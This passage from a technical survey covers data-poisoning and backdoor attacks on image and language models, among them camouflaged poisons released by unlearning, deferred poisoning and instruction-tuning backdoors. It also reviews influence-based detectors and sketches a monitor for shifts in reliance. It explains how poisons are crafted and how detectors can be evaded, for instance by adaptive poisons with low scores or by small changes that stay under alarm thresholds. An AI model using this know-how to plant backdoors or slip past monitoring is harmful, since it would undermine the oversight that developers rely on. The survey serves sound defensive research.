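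This is a surprisingly large effect for so small a deletion. Zhao and colleagues also trained models with less camouflage from the start, and the trigger worked only 22% of the time with 1,000 camouflage images and 35% with 250. If unlearning has the same effect as never having trained on the deleted images, going from 1,500 to 1,250 should therefore make little difference. First-Order unlearning may overshoot because it pushes the model away from what the deleted images taught it, but that can't explain the result for SISA, which retrains. The 250 deleted images might account for most of the suppression, but settling how much the model relied on them would require a comparison with full retraining.

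### Would a trial deletion find the attack?

Before deletion, the attacker influences what the model's predictions depend on. The model labels the target correctly, but only because of the camouflage. The natural test is to delete some data on purpose and see what changes. Di and colleagues did not try this as a defence, so we have to infer its value from how the attack works.

Deleting data at random would probably miss a camouflaged poisoning attack. To test robustness, Di and colleagues randomly removed 30% of the poisons and 30% of the camouflage. The poison still worked in all five trials, and the remaining camouflage still hid it in four of them. Random deletion reduces both groups by the same proportion, so they still offset each other. To reveal the attack, a deletion test has to remove much more of the camouflage than of the poison.

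An operator who doesn't know which images are camouflage could delete one contributor's data at a time and retrain. Each of the CIFAR-10 networks took about 45 minutes to train, so testing 1,000 contributors would take 750 hours on one graphics processor, without repeats to average out chance differences between runs. Influence values might replace some of these runs, although monitoring influence continuously has its own difficulties. An attacker could also defeat the test by supplying the poison and the camouflage from one account. Deleting that account's data would then remove both, and the target would keep its correct label.

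It takes much less computation to wait for an actual deletion request and compare the models before and after it, since the operator has to produce the new model anyway. This catches the attack before deployment only if the comparison includes the attacker's target. In *Hidden Poison* the overall accuracy hardly changes, and retraining changes some predictions by chance even without an attack. The operator of an image filter could keep a list of sensitive pictures and check each one after every deletion. For a backdoor, the list would have to include pictures with the attacker's trigger, which the operator doesn't have.

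Screening the data in advance may miss these attacks. Di and colleagues compared the internal features of poisons, camouflage and clean images for one successful attack and found similar distributions. They note, however, that a later defence against their method of making poisons might also work here. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024) describes an attack on unlearning that uses benign data. On CIFAR-10, none of the passive poison detectors evaluated in the paper found the attacker's examples.

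### Deferred Poisoning

Disturbing the input can also trigger the harm. *Deferred Poisoning* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2024) adds faint noise to training images so that the resulting model classifies ordinary pictures normally but makes many more mistakes on slightly altered ones. Fog or poor light might then mislead a car's recognition system, and an attacker would need to change the picture less to deceive it.

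The attack keeps the loss at each example low but makes it rise steeply nearby. If the loss is flat at a picture, changing the picture by a small amount h in one direction raises the loss by about half the curvature times h². With a curvature of 2 and a change of 0.1, the loss rises by 0.01. With a curvature of 200, it rises by 1, although the loss on the original picture is the same.

To make the noise, the attacker alternates between two steps. One trains a model on both the clean and the altered pictures, which keeps its loss low on both. The other holds the model fixed and adjusts the noise to minimise

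(loss on the altered picture) − (sum of the squared second derivatives of that loss)

The derivatives are with respect to the picture's pixels. Computing them all took about eight seconds per CIFAR-10 image, so the researchers used an approximation that measures curvature along a single direction and takes about 0.008 seconds. Altering all of CIFAR-10 took four hours. In the main experiments, no pixel changed by more than 3 on a scale of 0 to 255.

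The table gives two measures of robustness. One is the smallest change that DeepFool, a standard adversarial attack, needed to alter the model's answer, as a percentage of the image's size. The other is accuracy after adding Gaussian noise to the test images.

| Data and network | Accuracy, clean → poisoned | Smallest successful change, clean → poisoned | Accuracy with Gaussian noise, clean → poisoned |
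|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, DenseNet121 | 74% → 73% | 0.24% → 0.08% | not reported |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet18 | 72% → 72% | 0.28% → 0.09% | not reported |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet50 | 73% → 72% | 0.23% → 0.07% | not reported |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 89% → 75% | 1.19% → 0.32% | 80% → 45% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 81% → 76% | 1.24% → 0.39% | 60% → 41% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 78% → 73% | 1.21% → 0.45% | 63% → 37% |

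Poisoning barely changed accuracy on TinyImageNet, but it lowered VGG16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 14 points, which a developer with any idea of normal performance would notice. He and colleagues nevertheless describe the accuracy of clean and poisoned models as almost the same. They report results for random noise only on CIFAR-10, so the evidence that ordinary disturbances do harm comes from the models whose accuracy had already fallen. The lower starting point doesn't account for the whole difference, though, because Gaussian noise lowered the clean VGG16's accuracy by 9 points and the poisoned one's by 30.

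These results also depend on the attacker being able to alter every training image. When the attacker altered 40% of CIFAR-10, VGG16 kept an accuracy of 87%, and the smallest input change that fooled the model fell from 1.19% to 0.73%. When the attacker altered 20%, that figure was 1.03%, and the model was more robust to another adversarial attack than a model trained on clean data. The attack therefore suits someone who publishes a whole data set better than someone who contributes a few records to it.

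He and colleagues tested for stealth by comparing accuracy on clean images and inspecting the altered images by eye, with the added noise magnified five times. These tests provide little evidence of whether an automatic detector would find the altered images.

### Which curvature does the attack raise?

*Deferred Poisoning* raises the curvature of the loss with respect to the input, whereas the Hessian in the influence formula measures curvature with respect to the parameters. The two can differ even for the line y = βx, where half the squared error on a point has a second derivative of β² with respect to the input x and x² with respect to the slope β. Adding (3,6) to the three original points left the slope at 2, so the input curvature stayed at 4 for every point, but the total parameter curvature rose and reliance on (2,3) fell.

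The experiments support this. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that seeks parameters around which the loss is flat, gave the poisoned model essentially no protection. But training that directly reduced the loss's curvature with respect to the input restored most of the lost robustness against one adversarial attack. The model's reliance on individual training examples may also have changed, since the attacker altered the whole data set, but He and colleagues did not measure it.

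A noise test would reveal this attack before deployment. The developer adds noise to the validation images and runs the model on them again, which takes one extra pass for each kind of noise and no retraining. Searching for adversarial changes takes several passes per image but gives a more sensitive test. Interpreting the results is harder, because clean models lose accuracy too. Gaussian noise lowered accuracy by 21 points for the clean ResNet18 and 35 for the poisoned one, and a developer who saw only the second figure might blame the architecture. A reference model would provide the comparison, but it requires one more training run and a trusted data set that the attacker could not reach.

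## How well do influence values expose poisoning that changes predictions?

An operator could try to catch a sensitivity attack by computing influence values and looking for unusual ones. Researchers have tested that idea mainly on attacks where poisoned data make the model give a visibly wrong or harmful output. Those attacks should be easier to find than sensitivity attacks, because a handful of poisoned examples must together have a very large influence on the target to outweigh everything else the model has learned about it.

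### Why standard influence values miss poisons

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) start from this reasoning in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* and show that the usual estimators still miss the poisons. In a deliberately easy test, they trained a network to tell frogs from aeroplanes on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs plus 150 handwritten zeros, all labelled "aeroplane". The network labelled every new zero an aeroplane, whereas one trained without the 150 zeros labelled new zeros almost at random. The 150 images therefore explain nearly all of the network's behaviour on zeros, and a good estimator should rank them as the most influential examples for any new zero.

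Average precision measures how well a ranking places the planted images above the photographs. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.015 for a random one. Influence functions scored 0.029 and tended to put photographs of frogs at the top. TracIn, which sums gradient products over saved checkpoints, scored 0.309, the best of the existing methods.

Hammoudeh and Lowd call the cause the low-loss penalty. An example that the model already gets right with confidence has a very small gradient, so its influence value is also very small, even if it pushes the parameters in the same direction as a high-loss example. The zeros were easy to learn and reinforced one another, so their losses were generally several orders of magnitude below those of the photographs.

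The remedy is to divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. Applying this to TracIn gives a score called gradient aggregated similarity (GAS), a weighted sum of the cosines between the two gradients at each checkpoint. GAS raised average precision from 0.309 to 0.977. Renormalising the other estimators also helped, although influence functions reached only 0.215.

This correction changes what the score measures. Deleting one zero out of 150 would hardly alter the network, so a tiny influence value for that zero is a fair estimate of its leave-one-out effect. GAS finds the zeros because it doesn't factor in how much each one matters by itself. It is better at finding a group of poisons, but a high GAS score is not evidence that the model relies heavily on any single example.

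### Finding the target from the shape of the distribution

An operator rarely knows which input an attacker has targeted. Hammoudeh and Lowd look for it with a procedure called FIT, which uses the GAS scores of the training examples. These scores roughly follow a bell curve for an ordinary test input, but for a target, the poisons' scores form a separate clump far above the rest.

FIT scores how much each training example influences a given test input. It normalizes each score by subtracting the median and dividing by a measure of spread that a few extreme values cannot distort. The input's suspicion score is the κth largest normalized score, where the operator chooses κ. If κ is 10, an input looks suspicious only when at least ten training examples have an exceptionally high influence on it.

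Once the operator has a target, a second procedure removes the training examples with the most extreme scores, retrains the model and repeats until the suspect prediction changes. Hammoudeh and Lowd tried this on four published attacks.

| Attack | Attack success before | Poisons removed | Clean examples removed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in speech recognition | 99.8% | 98.4% | 0.07% | none |
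| Backdoor in image recognition | 90.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% | −0.1 points |
| Poisoned text, one target | 97.9% | 99.6% | 0.02% | +0.2 points |
| Poisoned images, one target | 77.9% | 65.1% | 0.02% | none |

The attack always stopped working on the chosen target, because the procedure runs until that happens. The attack's success rate on other inputs with the same trigger is more informative, and it fell from 100% to 4.7% for speech and from 90.5% to 11.9% for images. False-positive rates were also very low.

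These runs started from a known target, so they do not test detection and repair together. In separate tests, FIT identified the targets almost perfectly for the first three attacks. For the fourth, the true target's average rank was better than 1.25 among the inputs examined.

Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested an attacker who knew about the defence. They modified the fourth attack, which their method had handled worst, so that it shaped the poisons both to mislead the model and to have low GAS scores. The defence still worked, though average precision fell from 0.73 to 0.68 for finding the poisons and from 0.86 to 0.78 for finding the target. For three of the four pairs of classes, the repair procedure removed between 17% and 36% of the poisons before the target's label changed, leaving most of them in the data.

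This result is encouraging, but it covers only one optimised attack on one image data set. The attacker also had to use a rough stand-in for GAS, because the real score depends on a training run that has not happened yet. Memory limits restricted the stand-in to four checkpoints, so a better-equipped attacker might do more damage.

Hammoudeh and Lowd acknowledge that the method may fail if there are fewer poisons than κ, if the poisons are so numerous (10% of the data, say) that they are no longer outliers, or if the attacker finds poisons that change the prediction without looking more influential than clean data.

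### Altering the test input

A single wrong output can be enough to start an investigation. In *Δ-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) compute each training image's influence on that output, then alter the test image and compute the influence again. Each alteration gives the image a random label and blurs, rotates or recolours it. This should break the connection between the poisoned images and the error, so their influence should drop sharply. The influence of clean images should change less, and in no consistent direction.

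Because a single alteration gives many false alarms, the method flags a training image only if its influence drops below a threshold under nearly all of the alterations. The random label accounts for most of the poison detection. With only the label changed, the method still found nearly all the poisons in the backdoor attacks, but it flagged many more clean images.

Li and colleagues tested three attacks on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Two were backdoors, one with a visible patch (BadNet) and one with a faint pattern over the whole image. The third, Witches' Brew, keeps the correct labels and targets one test image. When models were retrained without the flagged images, the attack's success rate was below 5% in all six settings, compared with three settings for the next-best detectors. But most of the flagged images were clean. The last column below is calculated from the published precision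 and recall.

| Data and attack | Share of poisons found | Share of flagged images that were poisons | Clean images flagged, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, faint pattern | 100% | 13.3% | 3,300 (7%) |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 19.4% | 3.3% | 2,800 (6%) |
| CIFAR-10, BadNet | 99.1% | 17.6% | 2,300 (5%) |
| CIFAR-100, faint pattern | 100% | 2.9% | 4,200 (8%) |
| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 62.4% | 2.1% | 3,600 (7%) |
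| CIFAR-100, BadNet | 96.9% | 37.3% | 600 (1%) |

An operator willing to discard a few thousand good images can accept these rates, because accuracy barely changed after retraining. The rates would be far too high to justify accusing a contributor of fraud.

On CIFAR-10, the method missed four-fifths of the Witches' Brew poisons, and its score ranked poisons below clean images more often than above them. Yet retraining without the flagged images stopped the attack completely, while retraining without the missed poisons left it working every time. Li and colleagues conclude that a few poisons caused almost the whole effect. That may be right, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the flagged set also included about 2,800 clean images and the other set had none. Removing only the poisons that the method found would show whether removing the clean images mattered.

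An operator with no wrong output to trace can't count on starting from a suspicious training example instead. Li and colleagues tried this with a known Witches' Brew poison. It worked on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 it uncovered only 8.4% of the poisons and the attack still succeeded every time. They attribute this to the poisons depending on one another less than the wrong prediction depends on all of them together.

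### A version for instruction tuning

*Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* (Li, 2025) applies a similar test to language models that learn from instructions paired with answers. In the main attack, the poisoned texts replace people's names with "James Bond" and always carry a positive label. The detector negates the test text, for instance by adding "Not:" at the start, which reverses the sentiment but keeps the name. The influence of a normal training example should therefore switch sign, while a poisoned example's influence should stay strong and keep its sign.

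With one such transformation, the detector flagged 653 examples, of which 23 were poisons, a precision of 3.5%. Li then combined six transformations and tested them on 1,000 sentences, about 33 of them poisoned. One rule, which flags sentences whose scores vary a lot across the transformations, caught every poison but also flagged about 17 clean sentences. A stricter rule, which requires different kinds of transformation to agree, caught about 30 poisons and flagged no clean sentences.

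The improvement is large, but the test set is small. The ensemble also needed too much memory to use on TinyLlama, a bigger model with 1.1 billion parameters, which left only a simple threshold on the influence values. That threshold caught all the poisons, but about 94% of what it flagged was clean.

Li presents the method as needing no prior knowledge of the attack, but for the single-transformation test Li chose the 100 test texts with the most poison keywords, which requires knowing the trigger. A test on school mathematics problems avoided this by using the first 100 test questions. In that test, only 15 of the 100 most suspicious training examples were poisons, but removing all 100 stopped the planted behaviour without lowering accuracy.

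### Comparing an input with trusted examples

Keenan and colleagues assume the operator has a small set of trusted inputs, which the model answers correctly and for the right reasons. Without using the training data, they check whether the model's answer to a new input depends on the same parameters as its answers to the trusted inputs.

To compute the Bayesian influence function, the method records losses on many slightly altered copies of the model. For a new input, whose true label is unknown, it calculates the loss using the label the original model predicted. Suppose the model labels a new picture an aeroplane. If the alterations that make the model worse at recognising aeroplanes in trusted pictures also make it less sure of that label, the losses rise and fall together. If a trigger caused the prediction, the losses should be only weakly correlated.

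To compare this with other backdoor defences, Keenan and colleagues used the defence effectiveness rating:

rating = (fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

where a change in the other direction counts as zero. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts the attack's success from 100% to 5% and costs nine points of accuracy scores 0.93. That happens to be the average for their best online version, which judges each input as it arrives, over 25 combinations of attack and image collection with 5% of the training data poisoned. The next-best defence averaged 0.83.

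When the attacker poisoned only 0.1% of the data, the two averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59, not far above the rating for doing nothing. The ratings are also somewhat inflated because, for every detector that screens incoming inputs, Keenan and colleagues picked the threshold that gave the highest rating, which requires knowing which inputs carry the trigger. A real operator would have to choose a threshold some other way, perhaps by setting it to reject 5% of the trusted inputs.

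The results on language models are stronger. Scores measure the chance that a random prompt with the trigger looks more suspicious than a random clean one. On a two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, where the trigger was a biography suggesting that the user was a software engineer, the influence-based method scored 98%, compared with 76% for the best detector that uses the model's internal activations. On another model, which Keenan and colleagues had trained to hide its backdoor from an activation-based detector, the influence-based method scored 100% and the best alternative 91%. But the training had not tried to hide the backdoor from an influence-based detector, so this was not a test against an adaptive attacker.

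### Do hidden mechanisms sit in flat directions?

Keenan and colleagues suggest a geometric reason the method works. Small parameter changes in directions where the trusted loss has high curvature damage the model's ordinary predictions. A backdoor that relied on such changes would lower accuracy, and routine testing would probably catch it. A stealthy backdoor should therefore change the parameters mostly in flat directions, which don't affect predictions on clean inputs.

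To leading order, the covariance between two losses is a curvature-weighted product of their gradients. If one gradient has components only along the steep axes and the other only along the flat ones, every term in the product is zero, and so is the covariance that the detector looks for.

Real gradients don't separate so neatly. In a network with about 12,500 parameters, small enough to compute the full Hessian, the 208 steepest directions contained 90% of the squared length of the clean gradients. Reaching 90% for the gradients of backdoored inputs took 1,605 directions. Under the theory, a ratio must be above 1 for detection to succeed, and here it was only slightly above, at 1.15.

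The network in this check learned the clean task first and the backdoor afterwards, so it is less clear what happens when the poisons are present from the start. The derivation also assumes an invertible Hessian, which large networks don't have. Keenan and colleagues therefore call the derivation geometric intuition and say its assumptions still need to be checked on larger models.

The argument does not extend to sensitivity attacks, even though they too must leave ordinary predictions alone. The detector works only when an input's answer comes from an unusual mechanism. Adding the point (3,6) on the least-squares line made the loss steeper in the direction the model already used, but every prediction still came from the same slope, so the point created no new mechanism.

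The method's practical limits are its speed and its reliance on trusted examples. Checking one prompt took about 12 seconds on Gemma and 26 seconds on a Llama model with eight billion parameters, compared with about a tenth of a second for activation-based detectors on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a faster detector first and sending only the doubtful cases to theirs. Fifty trusted images were enough in one test, but the operator has to trust both the model's answers on them and how it reaches those answers. When 5% of the trusted images carried the same trigger as the attack, the detection score fell from 98% to 93% for the simplest version of the method and from nearly 100% to 88% for another.

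### Less favourable results on language models

In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (October 2025), Li, Zhao and colleagues report much worse results for influence values. They fine-tuned three language models with seven or eight billion parameters on ordinary instructions mixed with planted examples. They then gave each attribution method a bad output and tested whether it ranked the planted examples above the rest.

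The methods based on parameter gradients, including influence functions and TracIn, had average precisions between 0.04 and 0.11 on backdoors. For LESS, the strongest of them, only 5% to 8% of the 250 top-ranked examples were poisoned. These methods did better when the planted data were openly harmful instructions and answers, with LESS scoring between 0.59 and 0.73.

Li and colleagues' own method, RepT, scored 1.00 on backdoors for all three models and at least 0.997 on harmful data. It describes each example by the internal representation of the prompt's last token and by how the representation at the answer's first token would have to change to make that answer more likely. Both come from one layer of the network. RepT then ranks the training examples by how closely their descriptions match that of the bad output. Li and colleagues argue that parameter gradients fail because they spread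 the effect of one example thinly over billions of weights, where noise hides it.

This doesn't contradict the near-perfect scores in Keenan and colleagues' experiments, because the tasks differ. Their detector flags abnormal prompts and doesn't have to find the training examples responsible. It also compares how losses vary across many sampled models, rather than comparing two gradients at a single setting. Hammoudeh and Lowd did trace poisoned text to its source almost perfectly, but they used renormalised gradients, a different attack and a 125-million-parameter model.

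RepT's success is also limited evidence about reliance. Two prompts that contain the same trigger probably have similar representations, so the method could find the poisons by recognising the trigger. A high score shows that the model processes two examples similarly, but not whether removing one of them from the training set would change the output.

The most recent work in this line is about unintended harm. Fine-tuning on data that look harmless can weaken a model's refusal to help with dangerous requests. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) try to find the examples responsible by comparing each example's gradient with those of known unsafe answers. To reduce computation, they use only gradients from the last four blocks of the network and compress them.

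Their first test used models that had learned to write insecure code and, as a side effect, gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. It compared the gradients of insecure code and matched secure code with those of the harmful answers. The insecure code's gradient was the more similar one 60% of the time in a Qwen model and 87% of the time in a Mistral model. Chance would give 50%. Gradients can therefore connect training data with behaviour that has no obvious relation to it, though how well they do this varies greatly between models.

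Reddy and colleagues then scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning collection, and removed the top 20%. Models trained on the rest were less vulnerable to GCG, an automated attack that searches for text to make a model comply with harmful requests. The attack's success rate fell by up to 22%, and the models mostly kept their other abilities. Nobody knows which of the roughly 188,000 removed examples were harmful, so the false-positive rate is unknown. The result supports using gradient scores as a coarse filter but provides little evidence about their accuracy on individual examples.

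### What would a sensitivity attack give these methods to work with?

All of these experiments involve wrong, harmful or otherwise abnormal outputs. The last column of the table is an inference from how the methods and attacks work.

| Method | What it needs | Would a sensitivity attack supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| FIT, from Hammoudeh and Lowd | A list of inputs that includes the target, and a small group of training examples with unusual influence on it | Possibly, if the attack has one target and the operator thinks to check it |
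| Δ-Influence | One wrong output | Only if the attack changes the target's prediction, or after a deletion or disturbance exposes it |
| Transformed text, from Li | Test texts on which the poisons have a strong effect, and transformations that reverse normal influence | Not reliably, because the poisons may have no direct effect on any output |
| Trusted-set comparison, from Keenan and colleagues | Trusted examples, and an input that the model handles abnormally | The operator can supply the trusted examples, but there may be no abnormal input |
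| RepT | One bad output | Only if the attack changes an output |
| Gradient filter, from Reddy and colleagues | A set of unsafe outputs | Not unless the harm appears as unsafe answers |

*Truth Serum*, the privacy attack that adds mislabelled copies of someone's record, comes closest to meeting these requirements. The model usually mislabels the target, so an operator who ran it on that record would have a wrong output to trace. The copies all push the model in nearly the same direction, so they should stand out in a ranking by GAS. But the target is a private training record that looks like thousands of others, so the operator would have to check the training records as well as the usual test inputs.

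These methods cannot trace the added point (3,6). Its gradient is zero at the fitted slope, so it has no direction to renormalise. Earlier in training, when the slope was close to zero, (3,6) increased it, but so did each of the three original points. Because the model has only one parameter, all four points have a cosine of exactly 1, so GAS cannot distinguish the added point from the original ones.

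In *Hidden Poison*, the attacker adds camouflage to keep the model's prediction for the target correct until a deletion request removes the camouflage. FIT might well flag this target, because the attacker designed the camouflage so that training on it resembles training on the correctly labelled target, and GAS measures that kind of alignment. A few hundred camouflage images could therefore show up as an unusual group of highly influential examples behind a correct prediction. But the repair procedure removes the most influential examples until the prediction changes, so here it would delete the camouflage and stop once the model began to make the attacker's error.

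## What would a monitor for shifts in reliance measure, and could it be fooled?

Most poisoning detectors that have been tested start from a wrong or abnormal output, which a sensitivity attack may never produce. An operator could instead monitor reliance directly by computing influence values for each new version of the training set and looking for changes that ordinary data would not cause.

No published work appears to test such a monitor against an attack that leaves predictions unchanged. *Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) lists influence-based anomaly detection among the possible defences against the attack it presents, but does not test it. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes a test for a "sensitivity signature" in poisoned text summarisers, but that test measures how the summaries change when someone edits the input document. Defences for federated learning are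 of little help because they largely assume that attackers want to make the model worse, as Gao and colleagues point out. The design below is therefore an inference from how influence values and the known attacks work.

### Choosing a reference

The simplest reference is the previous version of the data. The operator trains one model on each version and compares how much the two models rely on each old example. But if the operator updates the reference with every release, an attacker can stay below the alarm threshold each time. An alarm set at a 10% change would miss twenty successive cuts of 9%, which together reduce reliance by 85%. Comparing against a fixed older version would reveal the accumulated change, although legitimate additions to the data will also have changed reliance by then.

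A trusted subset, which the operator collected or checked, is less likely to contain poison, but it is also smaller, and a model trained on fewer examples relies more on each of them. For a fairer comparison, the operator can keep the old data and replace the new batch with a trusted batch of the same size.

The operator needs repeated clean runs, because training is random. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing whole distributions of trained models. In a small regression task, removing the example with the largest effect on the distribution moved the average prediction only modestly but made predictions much more variable from run to run. Removing a different example shifted the average most. A monitor that tracked only average effects would miss an attack on that variability.

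The number of clean runs also limits how rare a false alarm can be. With 19 clean runs, a new clean run has a one-in-twenty chance of being the most extreme of the 20. Reaching a false-alarm rate of 0.1% by ranking alone takes 999 clean runs. An operator can use fewer runs by assuming the statistic follows a bell curve, but that assumption is least reliable in the tails, where the threshold lies.

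### What to compute

Self-influence is a natural measure for detecting privacy attacks, because these attacks aim to make the model depend more on one person's record. With the sampling method of Kreer and colleagues, one set of samples is enough for the whole training set. Storing the losses of 50,000 examples over 1,000 samples requires 50 million numbers, compared with billions for a full table of pairwise influences.

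The operator needs to look at the whole distribution, because an average would hide an attack on one record. If one self-influence value among 50,000 rises from 0.01 to 0.5, the average rises by only about 0.00001. A broader attack would change a measure of concentration, such as the top 1% of examples' share of total self-influence. This share is high even in clean models, so only a change from the reference would be informative.

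Adding up influence by supplier shows whose data gained importance, and the totals may be somewhat steadier than individual scores. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) traces models for tabular data back to their synthetic training data, and compares scores for single training tasks with totals for each mechanism that generated the tasks. Across seeds and checkpoints, grouping raised the stability of influence scores from 0.85 to 0.91, and that of TracIn from 0.80 to 0.84. Grouping by supplier should have a similar benefit, although suppliers are not the same as generating mechanisms. Opposite effects can cancel in a total, so the operator should also add up the absolute values.

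The monitor also needs a measure of curvature that doesn't depend on error, such as leverage in linear regression. Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, use a score of the same form for neural networks and call it self-influence. After they changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, the top fifth of images ranked by this score contained 94.1% of the mislabelled ones.

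They equate this score with classical leverage and explain the result by saying that mislabelled points lie in sparse regions of feature space. But changing an image's label at random doesn't change where the image lies in that space, so a score that depended only on inputs could not find randomly mislabelled points. The score presumably uses the label through the gradient of the network's output. A monitor should measure leverage and error separately, because a point can have high leverage and no error.

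### Monitoring the least-squares line

Suppose a least-squares line through the origin is fitted to the points (1,3), (2,3) and (1,3). Its slope is 2. Removing either copy of (1,3) lowers the slope by 0.2, and removing (2,3) raises it by 1, so the sizes of these leave-one-out effects add up to 1.4. If a data supplier then adds (3,6), which lies exactly on the line, the effects of the original points shrink to 0.07, 0.07 and 0.18. The new point has no effect, so the total is now 0.32. It has fallen by 77%, although the line and its predictions are the same as before.

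An operator would usually have influence values instead of retrained models. The attack reduces their absolute total from 0.67 to 0.27, which is still easy to see. But (2,3) accounts for exactly half of the total before and after the attack, because the extra curvature divides every influence value by 2.5. In this model, a monitor therefore has to track the absolute size of the values, because one that used only ranks, shares or correlations would miss the attack.

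Data from honest suppliers also reduce reliance. If honest suppliers contribute a second copy of each original point, the slope stays at 2, reliance on (2,3) falls to 0.25 and the total falls to 0.86. A fall is suspicious only if it is larger than the fall that a batch of the same size from honest suppliers would cause.

The operator can find the source of the change by removing each candidate in turn and recomputing the total. The table shows the result for the four-point data set.

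| Point removed on trial | Total over all remaining points | Total over the remaining original points |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| one copy of (1,3) | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| (2,3) | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| (3,6) | 1.40 | 1.40 |

The total reliance over all remaining points is ambiguous, because removing (2,3) also raises it sharply by making the line depend heavily on (3,6). If only the original points are counted, (3,6) is the only point whose removal raises the total. A monitor should therefore add up reliance over a fixed list of older examples, excluding the new batch.

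Second-order influence could replace some of these trial removals. For convex models, Li, Li and Chen derive a formula for how the influence of example i on a query changes when a little training weight moves to a candidate point z:

S(z) = uᵀ(H_z − H)v + (wᵀH_test v + uᵀH_i w)

Here u, v and w are the gradients for the query, example i and the candidate, each multiplied by the inverse of H, the Hessian of the average training loss. H_z, H_test and H_i are the Hessians for the candidate, the query and example i. The first term describes the change in curvature, and the bracketed terms describe how the gradients change as the parameters move. If the model fits the candidate exactly, the candidate's gradient is zero, so w is zero and only the curvature term remains.

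If the query is the slope and example i is (2,3), then S on the original three-point data is 3.5 for (3,6), 3 for (2,3) and −1.5 for (1,3), so the added point, (3,6), ranks first. The calculation needs only the old model, so an operator could screen a batch before training on it. Li, Li and Chen instead use the formula to bound how far influence scores can drift when the data change. Their algorithm compares every pair of training examples and inverts the full Hessian, which is impractical for a large network.

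### Which statistic should each attack move?

The entries below are predictions based on how each attack works. The experiments on these attacks did not measure these statistics over time or test whether a monitor would have raised an alarm.

| Attack | Predicted change | What could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| A point added exactly on the fit | Reliance on older examples falls and curvature rises | Honest data have the same effect |
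| *Truth Serum*, with mislabelled copies of a record | Self-influence of that record rises | One record hardly changes an average |
| *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, with decoys for a secret number | Self-influence of the secret's digits rises | The rest of the text dilutes the change |
| Faint noise that raises a payment | The supplier's share of influence rises | Honest suppliers of rare or difficult images also have large shares |
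| Synthetic batch in federated learning, from Gao and colleagues | The client's share of credit rises | The server may have no earlier honest score for that client |
| Altered model weights, from Yadav and colleagues | Scores differ from those of a model that the auditor retrains on the same data | Scores vary between honest runs |
| *Hard to Forget*, with records that are expensive to delete | Deleting the supplier's records moves the parameters further | Some honest records are unusual too |
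| *Hidden Poison*, with camouflaged poisons | Two groups have large, opposite influences on one target | The effects cancel in a total, and the target may not be among the queries |
| PoisonM, with poisoned membership tests | Other texts gain or lose influence on the disputed text | The operator may not include that text among the queries |
| *Deferred Poisoning*, with steep loss around each input | Curvature with respect to the input rises | Reliance on training examples may not change at all |

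No single statistic covers the whole table. An operator worried about payments would watch supplier totals, and one worried about privacy would watch individual records. To protect secrets in text, the operator would have to watch individual tokens, since a few digits contribute little to the loss on a long passage. Kreer and colleagues' method can do this without extra sampling, because the language model already computes its loss token by token.

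### Influence also shifts in clean training

A sudden change in influence can happen without an attack. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small two-layer linear network to list the features of animals and plants. The network first learns to tell animals from plants, and later mammals from birds. Extra weight on the dog example helps the network with sparrows in the first stage, because both are animals, but hurts it in the second. The dog's influence on the sparrow therefore changes sign during training, and it peaks when the network starts to learn a new distinction. They found a similar pattern when they retrained the network without the dog and compared the losses throughout training, so the changes are not just errors in the influence estimates.

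Their explanation uses the cloud of models behind the Bayesian influence function. During a transition, the cloud may split into two clumps that correspond to the old and new ways of solving the task. The split adds a term to the covariance between the losses on two examples:

π(1 − π) × (difference in loss on example i) × (difference in loss on example j)

where π is the share of the cloud in one clump and the differences are between the clumps' average losses. If the two differences are 2 and 3, the extra term is 1.5 when the clumps are equal and only 0.06 when one of them holds 99% of the cloud.

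Lee and colleagues found similar changes in influence in the Pythia language models. Influence between tokens that continue a repeated pattern began to grow around training step 128, kept growing for about 30,000 steps, and then fell. Opening and closing delimiters, such as brackets, had a helpful influence on each other early in training, but this soon reversed. The leave-one-out check covers only the toy network, so there is weaker evidence that true reliance follows the same course in language models.

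Two clean runs could look very different at the same training step if one reaches a transition slightly earlier. Comparing models at the same overall loss would help, but two models can reach the same loss with different mixes of skills. An operator could save several checkpoints from each run and look for a difference that persists after both runs have passed the transition. A benign new batch might also change when a transition happens, for example by adding many texts with repeated patterns.

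Even a monitor with a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms in a large data set. At a rate of 0.1%, it would flag about 1,000 of a million clean examples. If the data also contained 100 poisoned examples and the monitor caught every one, only about 9% of the flagged examples would be poisoned.

Grouping the flags by supplier helps if false alarms are independent. Suppose that 1,000 suppliers contribute 1,000 examples each, and that the monitor wrongly flags one honest example in 1,000. An honest supplier would then average one false flag, and its chance of getting ten or more would be less than one in a million. But false alarms probably aren't independent, because unusual data come in clusters. A hospital that specialises in rare diseases could get dozens of flags on the records that make its contribution valuable. A high count is therefore a reason to examine a supplier's data,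 but it doesn't prove an attack.

### How reliable are the estimates?

In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of the first two examples of the digit 1. An example received a high influence score when it appeared early and a much lower one when it appeared later. Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK (a method that compares compressed gradients) all gave inconsistent results when the order of the data changed.

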